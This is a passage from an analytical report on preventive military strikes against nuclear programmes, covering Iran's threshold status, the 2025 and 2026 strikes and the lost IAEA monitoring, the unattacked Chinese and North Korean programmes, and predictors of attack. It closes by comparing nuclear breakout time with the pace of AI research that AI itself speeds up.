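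Estimates soon included how many bombs Iran could fuel as well as how quickly. Ford (2025) cites calculations by the Institute for Science and International Security that by early 2024 Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for seven bombs in a month and thirteen in five months. That summer Iran was adding some 1,400 advanced centrifuges at Fordow. The Institute's founder, David Albright, thought these could cut the time needed to make enough for three bombs to ten days, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

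Signs of work on the weapon itself were harder to judge. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) reports that in June 2024 American and Israeli officials disclosed computer modelling that could help Iran design a bomb, and that the United States privately warned Iran about it. In 2025, American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a bomb.

### Life on the threshold

Ford calls a country in this position a "virtual" or "latent" nuclear weapons state. Others call it a threshold state, one that could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Iran had bargaining power, and perhaps hoped that its neighbours would treat it as cautiously as they would a nuclear power, but it had no bomb to deter an attack.

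When Iran accumulated a bomb's worth of 60% uranium in 2022, it went well beyond the red line Netanyahu had drawn at the UN. Neither the government in power for most of that year nor Netanyahu's own, which took office that December, bombed the enrichment plants at the time. Later Israeli warnings were vaguer. Israel's national security adviser threatened Iran with severe consequences "if you cross the red line", in remarks quoted by Crisis Group, but did not say where the line now was. The vagueness made it harder for Iran to stop just short of the line, but it also meant that Iran could not know which step would bring an attack.

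Iran never crossed Obama's line, since it had no weapon and was not known to have accumulated uranium at 90%. But the line was useful only while Washington could detect a breakout and act in time. Levi had allowed two weeks for even a hurried American strike, and breakout time had fallen to less than a week, so Iran might finish enriching first. The United States could then be sure of enforcing its line only by attacking before Iran crossed it.

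The JCPOA's standard of a one-year breakout time had also become harder to restore. Iran could ship out its uranium and dismantle its centrifuges, but its engineers would still know how to build and run advanced models, a gain that the Arms Control Association (2024) calls irreversible. A new agreement would have needed stricter limits to achieve the same breakout time.

In April 2025 JINSA's *Last Best Chance* (2025) said that time had run out and urged Washington to prepare with Israel for a strike. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, was by then negotiating with Iran. In May he called enrichment itself the red line and said that the United States could not accept even 1% of an enrichment capability. Iran had been enriching uranium at Natanz since 2007, so this red line came too late to deter it from starting. The line could serve only as a demand to dismantle the plants or as a reason to bomb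 them.

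## The 2025 strikes on Iran and what followed

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while Witkoff's negotiations were still under way, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the plants where Iran was estimated to be able to make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium in less than a week. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. The agency has been unable to check the uranium enriched to 60% since the strikes, including after a second war in 2026.

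### Twelve days in June

The IAEA had sent its Board a report on Iran on 31 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but none of a current illicit nuclear programme.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), mostly concerns old work. Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which the IAEA linked to an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. The agency could not tell what had become of the material. The Board also noted Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium and supported the talks between Iran and the United States. According to the German broadcaster DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members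 abstained and two did not vote, which left 19 of the 35 in favour.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant and better centrifuges for Fordow. It notified the IAEA of the plant, at Isfahan, the same day. A rule Iran accepted in 2003 required it to declare the plant as soon as it decided to build it, but Iran had stopped applying the rule in 2021. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing that day, and the inspectors have never seen the plant.

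Israel's campaign lasted until 24 June. It hit nuclear sites, missile bases and senior commanders, and killed an estimated 14 nuclear scientists, according to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). On 22 June the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American bombers dropped two GBU-57s, bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets, on the underground enrichment hall at Natanz, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. They aimed the same weapon at the ventilation shafts at Fordow.

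### What triggered the attack

The IDF's *Information on the Iranian Nuclear Project* (2025), published on the first day of the strikes, describes Iran as approaching "the point of no return". According to the document, Iran was producing thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium, had dispersed its enrichment among fortified underground sites, and had made "concrete progress" on components for a bomb. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli military intelligence had warned in writing in January 2025 about weapon work. This intelligence persuaded Israel's security establishment to support an attack, according to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*.

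American intelligence had reached a different conclusion less than three months earlier. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on 25 March that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider (2025) also quotes her warning that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, and that this had probably emboldened those who wanted them.

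Both assessments could be right, because engineers can work on components before anyone orders a bomb. Just Security attributes the disagreement partly to different views of how much the missing order mattered if Iran could build a weapon quickly once it came. Israel had also concluded that Iran intended to rush to build a bomb because its allied militias across the region were collapsing. CIA director John Ratcliffe took a similar view of the missing order at a closed Senate hearing on 17 June, comparing Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down a 100-yard field. His comparison described how close Iran was to a bomb but did not show that Iran had decided to build one.

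The timing of the attack does not fit any publicly declared limit. In *Iranian scientists were secretly developing nuclear weapon components*, Lappin cites a defence official who said that Netanyahu and his defence minister approved the attack on 9 June.

| Possible trigger | Position when Israel attacked |
|---|---|
| Netanyahu's 2012 limit, just short of a bomb's worth of 20% uranium | Iran had gone well past it by 2022 |
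| Obama's line, a nuclear weapon | Iran was not known to have crossed it |
| Witkoff's line, any enrichment at all | Iran had been enriching at Natanz since 2007 |
| The Board's finding of non-compliance | It came three days after Israel's decision |
| The new plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it three days after Israel's decision |
| Work on weapon components | Israeli intelligence had been warning of it since January |

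Israel may have known about the Isfahan plant before Iran declared it, but the declaration cannot have prompted Israel's decision to attack. Iran's weapon work is the most plausible nuclear trigger, but it does not explain why Israel attacked in June rather than in February or September, and no outsider could have observed Iran reach a threshold.

Israel also had non-nuclear reasons to strike. Its military said in a summary, reported by Israel National News, that Iran was preparing to triple its production of precision missiles. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran's missile and drone attack in April 2024 accelerated Israeli thinking about a strike, and that the military felt much better prepared after a further exchange in October. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* likewise cites an "operational window" alongside the "point of no return".

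Israel seems to have attacked because it feared what Iran might do soon and believed the attack had a good chance of success. Its reasoning over Osirak was similar, except that Iran had no reactor about to start up, so Israel had no obvious deadline for attacking. The 2025 attack is an awkward precedent for MAIM as a policy, because a threat can deter recursion only if the target knows which step to avoid, and Iran did not know which step would lead to an attack.

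### Months or years

President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. His own agencies were less sure, and the best-known estimates measure different things.

| Source | What it estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Time to restore Iran's nuclear capabilities | 3–4 months |
| Some non-governmental experts | A more realistic timeframe than the agencies' | 8–12 months |
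| CIA | Shortest time to a first warhead | 12–24 months |
| Albright and colleagues | Condition of the sites after five months | "significantly set back", no date given |

The first three figures come from PISM, which gives little of the evidence behind them. The CIA considered both the surviving uranium and the damage to the centrifuges. Its estimate is longer than the DIA's partly because building a warhead takes much more than restoring enrichment. Even so, the difference between three months and two years is large for a government that has to decide whether to attack again.

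Albright and colleagues relied mainly on satellite images, which show buildings and craters well but little of what is inside a mountain. As of November 2025, they had seen no repairs to the enrichment buildings or power supply at Natanz. Iran had spread at least 19 of its cooling units around the complex, presumably to protect them from another attack. The tunnel entrances at Fordow were still full of soil. The plant that made uranium hexafluoride at Isfahan was in ruins, as was the main workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj. Their institute had earlier estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the three known enrichment plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

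The DIA estimated how quickly Iran could rebuild once it decided to, so the figure is hard to test if Iran has not made that decision. Breakout time is hard to test for the same reason. Iran had made little visible progress after five months, which makes the DIA's figure look too short in hindsight, but Iran may not have tried to rebuild. Gabbard stated in written testimony in March 2026 that Iran had not rebuilt its enrichment capability, according to TIME (2026).

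### What the bombs did not destroy

The strikes cut Iran's enrichment capacity at the known plants to roughly zero, but they did not undo the enrichment already done. If Iran can access its 60% material, it needs only about 62 SWU of further enrichment to make enough uranium for one bomb.

Iran would need very few centrifuges to do that. Suppose it kept 220 machines, 1% of the number it lost, and each performed no better than its oldest model, at one SWU a year. In a small hidden plant, they would take about three and a half months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Advanced centrifuges would be several times faster. Iran would still have to connect the machines, power them and make them work together, but it would not need to rebuild Natanz.

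Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it kept. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so even before the war it could not count the centrifuges that Iran had built but not yet installed. One place Iran could put them is Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz, where it has been digging tunnels for a centrifuge assembly plant. Albright and colleagues think the halls are large enough for enrichment too. Neither Israel nor the United States visibly attacked the site in June 2025, and by that November the tunnels looked nearly finished.

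Other losses will be harder to work around. Without the hexafluoride plant at Isfahan, Iran cannot easily make new feed for its centrifuges, though its 60% uranium is already hexafluoride. The bombing also wrecked a building where Iran could have turned enriched uranium into metal, a necessary step towards a bomb. This damage is a reason to take the CIA's longer estimate seriously.

Iran acted more quickly at some sites linked to weapon design. Albright and colleagues saw extensive clean-up at three of them, which might have been preparation for rebuilding or an attempt to remove evidence. Iran had also nearly finished rebuilding Taleghan 2, which Israel destroyed in 2024. The site now holds a large cylindrical chamber that could be used to test high explosives for a bomb, though the images are not enough to establish its purpose. The killing of 14 scientists must have weakened Iran's expertise,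 but the country had decades of experience spread across many institutions.

### The missing 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. News reports still use that figure, though it applies only to that date. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency inferred the remaining 8 kg from Iran's declarations and its enrichment plants' past output.

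That day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, and at the end of July it reminded Iran that the agency's check was overdue. By mid-November 2026 the agency had been without access for 17 months.

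Iran and the IAEA came close to restoring inspections once. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Araghchi agreed on procedures covering all of Iran's declared sites, and Iran promised a report on the bombed ones. Inspectors then visited the Bushehr power plant and several undamaged sites in Tehran. They had made 12 visits by late 2025, none to a bombed site, according to INSS (2025). On 20 November the Board urged Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

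By then the agency had lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors know where material has been. According to the IAEA's November 2025 report, the loss covers both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at the bombed sites. To restore continuity, inspectors would need Iran's account of the material and would then have to verify that account, possibly among damaged cylinders under rubble.

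In late 2025, Grossi still thought that all the uranium enriched to 60% was at the sites where it had been during the strikes. In March 2026 he placed more than half of it at Isfahan, according to PISM. That would be over 220 kg, enough for about five bombs. The tunnels there seem to have escaped destruction, according to *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a Reuters story carried by Dawn. The IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic at their entrance.

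Analysts disagree about what that traffic means. PISM found no sign by March 2026 that Iran had recovered its uranium, and thought some images suggested it was in no hurry. Albright and colleagues had noticed an open portal in November 2025 and new barriers that appear designed to stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. They thought the tunnels were the most likely place for Iran to keep something very valuable, possibly the uranium, the new enrichment plant or both. The images support either reading because they don't show what the trucks are carrying. In June 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

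### Sanctions and a second war

In September 2025, three months after the strikes, Britain, France and Germany used the JCPOA's snapback provision to restore the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted. The restored resolutions again order Iran to suspend enrichment. Albright and colleagues expect the sanctions to make rebuilding harder, because Iran would have to import much of the equipment. The IAEA has since reported on Iran's compliance, but without access it cannot tell whether Iran is obeying the order.

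Iran and the United States resumed indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon "within two weeks". According to TIME, Grossi had said the day before that there was "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". Gabbard wrote in her testimony that Iran had not rebuilt its enrichment, but she omitted that passage when she spoke. When a senator asked whether she had omitted it because the president had called the threat imminent, she did not withdraw the written version.

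Trump's claim had little public evidence behind it. To meet a two-week timeline, Iran would have needed a working enrichment plant that nobody had reported and a weapon ready to receive the uranium. But the inspectors could not rule out a secret plant. Before June 2025, they could at least say how much uranium Iran had at its declared plants and whether it was enriching there.

The second war did little damage to the main nuclear sites. By the end of March the attackers had struck Natanz twice and had avoided damaging Fordow and Isfahan further, according to PISM. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. An attack also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. Iran retaliated against targets in the Gulf states, including data centres.

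Someone has to enter a tunnel closed by bombing to establish what it contains. PISM considered whether American troops could seize the uranium. Even a raid on Isfahan alone would need nuclear experts, heavy digging equipment and at least a battalion to hold off Iranian counterattacks. If the raid succeeded, Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% elsewhere for three or four bombs, and more than 8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

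### The June 2026 memorandum

Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated a wider deal. Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its main terms. Both countries promised to end military operations and not to threaten or use force against each other, and Iran repeated its commitment never to develop nuclear weapons. They would settle the future of the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, and negotiate over enrichment within 60 days. The United States committed to "terminate all types of sanctions". When American officials read a draft to journalists, they had described only a waiver that would not end sanctions permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign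 initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

Dilution would have greatly lengthened breakout time. If Iran had diluted its 60% uranium with natural uranium to the level of ordinary reactor fuel, the work remaining for a bomb would have risen from about 62 SWU to roughly 2,000. Inspectors would also have had to find and measure the material first, so the memorandum promised an accounting of the stockpile that neither bombing campaign had achieved.

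The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV blames Washington for reimposing sanctions and launching strikes in *US MoU commitments broken the moment they were spoken* (2026). Negotiators met twice to discuss carrying out the memorandum, but talks on a final peace never opened. The memorandum's 60-day window expired on 17 August without an extension, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). Al Bawaba's *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires* (2026) reports that Trump said that day he did not intend to extend it.

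No agreement has replaced it. Araghchi said at the end of October that Iran saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal, and moved Vice-President JD Vance from the negotiations to domestic matters. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), he is also unlikely to escalate, because the war is unpopular at home.

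### No inspections under threat

According to Reuters, the IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the exact location or condition of the plant that inspectors should have visited on the first day of the 2025 war, or whether the plant contained nuclear material. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would not allow a visit. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where much of the uranium enriched to 60% may be. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears that Iran could be moving uranium towards the plant.

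Iran told the agency that month that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while Trump kept making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" to attack it, especially its nuclear facilities. It also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr facility since the 2026 war began.

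The IAEA rejects the legal argument, because Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and Iran cannot suspend it. Iran's practical concern is harder to dismiss, because inspectors need to know exactly where the uranium is and an attacker would want the same information. Iran has complained about a recent American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has asked the IAEA to keep its findings confidential. In 2025 Iran barred two inspectors after the agency discovered that they had taken pages describing the inside of Fordow back to Vienna. The IAEA regretted the mistake, but said that the pages did not compromise the plant's security and that barring the inspectors was unjustified.

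The threat of attack gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors out even if it is not building a bomb, so their absence is weaker evidence of its intentions than it would be in peacetime. Iran can also use the threat as an excuse to hide its uranium.

### Less capacity, but no measure of it

The case that force set Iran back is strong for the known plants. Iran had been adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60% until the day of the attack. In late 2025 Grossi found no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment, and Gabbard agreed in a written statement the following March. Unless Iran has a secret plant, the attack probably set it back by much more than the three or four months the DIA estimated.

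In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, regards the strikes as a major blow to both Iran's programme and international verification. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), which has been more willing to credit the strikes with success, described a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring" a year later. These judgements are compatible because the same campaign destroyed centrifuges and caused inspectors to lose track of uranium.

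The loss was limited, because Iran had restricted inspections since 2021 and inspectors could already have given only a few days' warning of a breakout. But each visit that found the uranium in its place was also evidence that Iran had not broken out, and governments no longer have that evidence.

On balance, the strikes delayed the part of the programme that outsiders could see, but left them knowing much less about what remained. Whether that was worthwhile depends on whether Iran has a hidden plant and wants a bomb. PISM interprets Iran's slowness to recover the uranium as a sign of indecision, which would distinguish Iran from Iraq after Osirak. It also warns that some Iranian factions may conclude from two wars that being close to a bomb does not protect Iran and that only having one would.

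## China and North Korea: programmes that were not attacked

Iraq, Syria and Iran are a biased sample because they were selected for having been bombed. The sample leaves out cases in which governments were just as alarmed and drew up plans to attack, but held back. Anyone who studies only these three countries will overestimate how often alarm leads to attack. They will also struggle to identify what caused the attacks, because the fears Israel had about Osirak may have been just as strong in cases where nobody struck.

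*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, collects cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but did not carry it out. The table lists six of them and adds what became of each programme.

| Considered by | Target | When | The target's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | First test in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | An arsenal Israel has never confirmed |
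| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | First tests in 1998 |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Had tested in 1974, tested again in 1998 |
| South Korea, then the United States | North Korea | 1991 and 1994 | First test in 2006 |

All six targets had or acquired nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran are not known to have built any. Some of this contrast comes from how attackers choose their targets, so it is weaker evidence for bombing than it appears. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility and that neither was close to a bomb. A programme that one raid can cripple is also less likely to succeed even if nobody attacks it.

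### China before its 1964 test

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate about China from declassified records. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". By April the Joint Chiefs of Staff had listed ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban, including sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes on Chinese nuclear plants, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

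General Curtis LeMay, who was known as a hawk, wrote in the covering memo that overt force was "unrealistic". China might sign an agreement under pressure and then break it, and if the United States acted alone, it would have to expect retaliation and escalation.

Planning continued anyway. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid, which he said CIA officials considered feasible. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. In December the chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes. The plan required a great many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

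#### The approach to Moscow

LeMay's memo suggested that Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in. China and the Soviet Union were by then quarrelling openly, and Kennedy hoped to exploit the split. He was even willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked. Bundy raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963 but made no progress. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

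Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes another record from the period, in which William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, mentioned an "accidental drop". He presumably meant a bombing that Washington and Moscow would arrange together and pass off as a mistake. It is hard to imagine how either country could have made such a mistake believable so deep in the Chinese interior.

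#### Looking for the wrong bomb

According to Burr and Richelson, American intelligence assumed that China's first nuclear test would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first tests had. Analysts therefore watched Baotou, where they mistook a uranium-processing plant for a plutonium reactor. They also judged the enrichment plant at Lanzhou too small to make weapon-grade uranium, when it was only months away from doing so.

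In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. A US intelligence estimate of 26 August concluded that the site could be ready in two months, but that China would not test before the end of the year because it lacked the plutonium. Chinese workers had assembled the device a week earlier. On 15 October CIA scientists changed their forecast to a test within six to eight months, and China tested the next day. Fallout samples then showed that the bomb had used uranium, not the plutonium that the August estimate had assumed it needed.

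An American attack timed by these estimates could easily have come too late. If it had concentrated on Baotou, it might also have left the bomb material at Lanzhou untouched. The Americans had spy planes and satellites over both sites but had misunderstood what each one did.

#### Why Washington stood aside

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, began the first detailed civilian analysis of an attack on China's nuclear facilities in late 1963. He had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would stay cautious, because the United States could destroy it and it could not destroy the United States. In his study, finished in April 1964, he estimated that bombing would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years and that China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. He also thought the United States might not know all the targets, and that China might retaliate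 against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. The one large benefit he saw was that an attack would remove India's most immediate reason for building its own bomb.

Bundy thought the State Department was playing down the political consequences of a Chinese bomb, and he was still drawn to using force. But on 15 September he and the president's other senior advisers decided that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Lyndon Johnson agreed the same day. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate and did not want a war with China over Vietnam. His advisers left open the possibility of acting with Moscow until Dobrynin told Bundy, ten days later, that Chinese nuclear weapons were of no importance to the Soviet Union or the United States.

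With hindsight, Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious China proved much more accurate than Kennedy's fears. George Rathjens, an arms control official who reviewed Johnson's study after the test, thought it underrated the danger because losing two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than China. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, though a strike that delayed China's programme by only four or five years might not have prevented that.

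### North Korea and the price of a strike

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which Al Kibar later resembled, started up in the mid-1980s. In the early 1990s the IAEA found irregularities in North Korea's accounts and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1994 Yongbyon held enough spent fuel for five or six bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. North Korea was also building two larger reactors and a second reprocessing line, which could have produced material for up to 30 more bombs a year.

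William Perry, the secretary of defence, and his aide Ashton Carter prepared a possible conventional strike on the reactor complex. In the Belfer Center's *Crisis Last Time*, they recall also preparing for the war that could have followed, which they say would have been "disastrous for all sides". Seoul is about 50 km from the border, and much of it is within range of North Korean artillery. When President Clinton asked about the cost of a war, a general answered "One million killed and one trillion spent", according to PBS's *20 Years Later Commemorating War Averted*. Clinton said nobody had told him that before.

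South Korea would have suffered most of the damage in a war. In a record published by the National Security Archive, a South Korean official named Rhee told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out". Perry assured him that the United States would not start one.

These figures describe a full war, which a raid on one site might not have caused. North Korea could have decided not to retaliate, as Syria did in 2007, because a war would probably have destroyed its government. But if it had retaliated, Seoul would have been at risk. The benefits of a raid were also uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve* reports South Korean estimates from 1994 that the North already had enough plutonium for one to three weapons. Bombing the reactor would not have destroyed plutonium that North Korea had already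 separated and could hide.

Clinton also had an alternative to a strike. In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and met Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, and serious negotiations followed. Under the Agreed Framework, signed on 21 October, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors. The United States promised to help replace them and to supply oil in the meantime. It is therefore impossible to know whether the expected losses would have prevented a strike if North Korea had refused to talk.

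#### From the freeze to the 2006 test

The freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon lasted about eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China. It held after North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998, despite calls in Washington and Tokyo to abandon the deal. It broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of pursuing uranium enrichment in secret and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and began extracting plutonium from the spent fuel it had stored since 1994.

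The United States and others warned North Korea at each stage of its programme. In May 2003 President George W. Bush and South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, declared that they would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. In February 2005 North Korea announced that it had them. On 6 October 2006 the UN Security Council urged it not to carry out a nuclear test, and it did so three days later. Bush responded that day by warning North Korea not to transfer nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. The United States had not enforced its red line against possessing nuclear weapons, and now drew a new one against transferring them. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but no country attacked North Korea.

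Eleven months later, Israel destroyed a similar reactor at Al Kibar in Syria. Syria could not threaten retaliation comparable to an attack on Seoul. The comparison is imperfect because the likely attackers were different countries and North Korea had by then tested a bomb. Still, it suggests that the danger a reactor poses does not reliably predict whether anyone will bomb it.

### What predicts an attack

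To account for programmes that were not attacked, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made this more likely. Their data include wartime raids, such as the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991.

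Three conditions stood out:

- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- Their foreign policy interests diverged.

Past violence had a statistically significant effect, but its size is uncertain. The estimated coefficient is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that another team reproduced this result from the original data and code. Because that team used the same data, the reproduction confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

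Choosing the cases is difficult because "seriously considered" is a matter of judgement, and the evidence may stay secret for decades. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the China deliberations as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and only later declassifications showed how much planning there had been. Researchers can also overestimate how seriously a state considered an attack. During a border conflict in 1969, a Soviet writer with KGB connections published a threat against China's nuclear sites. Fuhrmann says Moscow seriously contemplated striking them, whereas Perkovich (2026) quotes a study that found no evidence it ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. Both could be right if the Soviets were considering conventional bombing.

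The study's most surprising result is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to hold states back, but the individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann writes that military risks helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, though he concedes in a note that many such factors were statistically insignificant. He also reports that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant before India called it off at the last minute, and that fear of condemnation was one reason India held back in the 1980s.

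Most attacks took place during wars, which may partly explain the result. A state at war has less to fear from retaliation because its enemy is already attacking it. Iran raided Osirak in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times. Counting attacks together with plans for attacks may also hide the effect of retaliation, if the threat of it mainly affects whether a government carries out a plan it has already made. The statistical result is therefore weak evidence that retaliation does not matter in peacetime.

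The three conditions predict which programmes are in danger better than they predict which will be bombed. China and North Korea met all three, but neither programme was attacked. Both countries were autocracies hostile to the United States, and both had fought it in the Korean War.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also doubted that bombing would achieve much against dispersed sites, possible secret plants and a skilled workforce. Their forecast proved wrong when Israel attacked in 2025, but by then the first of these reasons no longer applied, because the two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024.

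### Weaker targets without nuclear weapons

Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons, and each was militarily weaker than its attacker. Iran retaliated, but it could not threaten Israel or the United States with nuclear destruction. These strikes are therefore much better evidence of how a state will treat a weaker one than of how it will treat one that can inflict unbearable damage in return, as the United States and China could on each other in a dispute over AI.

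Nuclear weapons do not always protect a programme from attack. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, when most governments believed Israel had the bomb. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and Iraq was already losing a war. North Korea had perhaps one or two bombs in 1994, or none, but it was safe enough because it could devastate Seoul without them.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, although Iran had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds a similar pattern across many countries. The risk of attack rises as a state approaches the bomb and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. The threat of preventive attack therefore gives a state close to a bomb reason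 both to stop and to finish quickly.

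## Can a breakout time be estimated for AI recursion?

A threat against a rival's AI project is useful only if there is time to carry it out. For enrichment, analysts estimate that time as breakout time, dividing the remaining work by the capacity to do it. They can set up the same calculation for AI research and count some of the inputs, chiefly chips. But AI that does AI research also speeds up the research, and nobody has measured by how much. In the illustration below, changing only the assumed speedup changes the estimate from more than eight years to about one.

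### Matching the terms

| In enrichment | In AI research | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Chips | Well for counting, less well for output |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | Existing models and algorithms | Partly: both store past work, but a model is easy to copy |
| Enrichment level | Share of AI research that AI systems do | Poorly: no agreed unit |
| One bomb's worth (25 kg of uranium-235) | A decisive capability | Hardly at all: no agreed definition |

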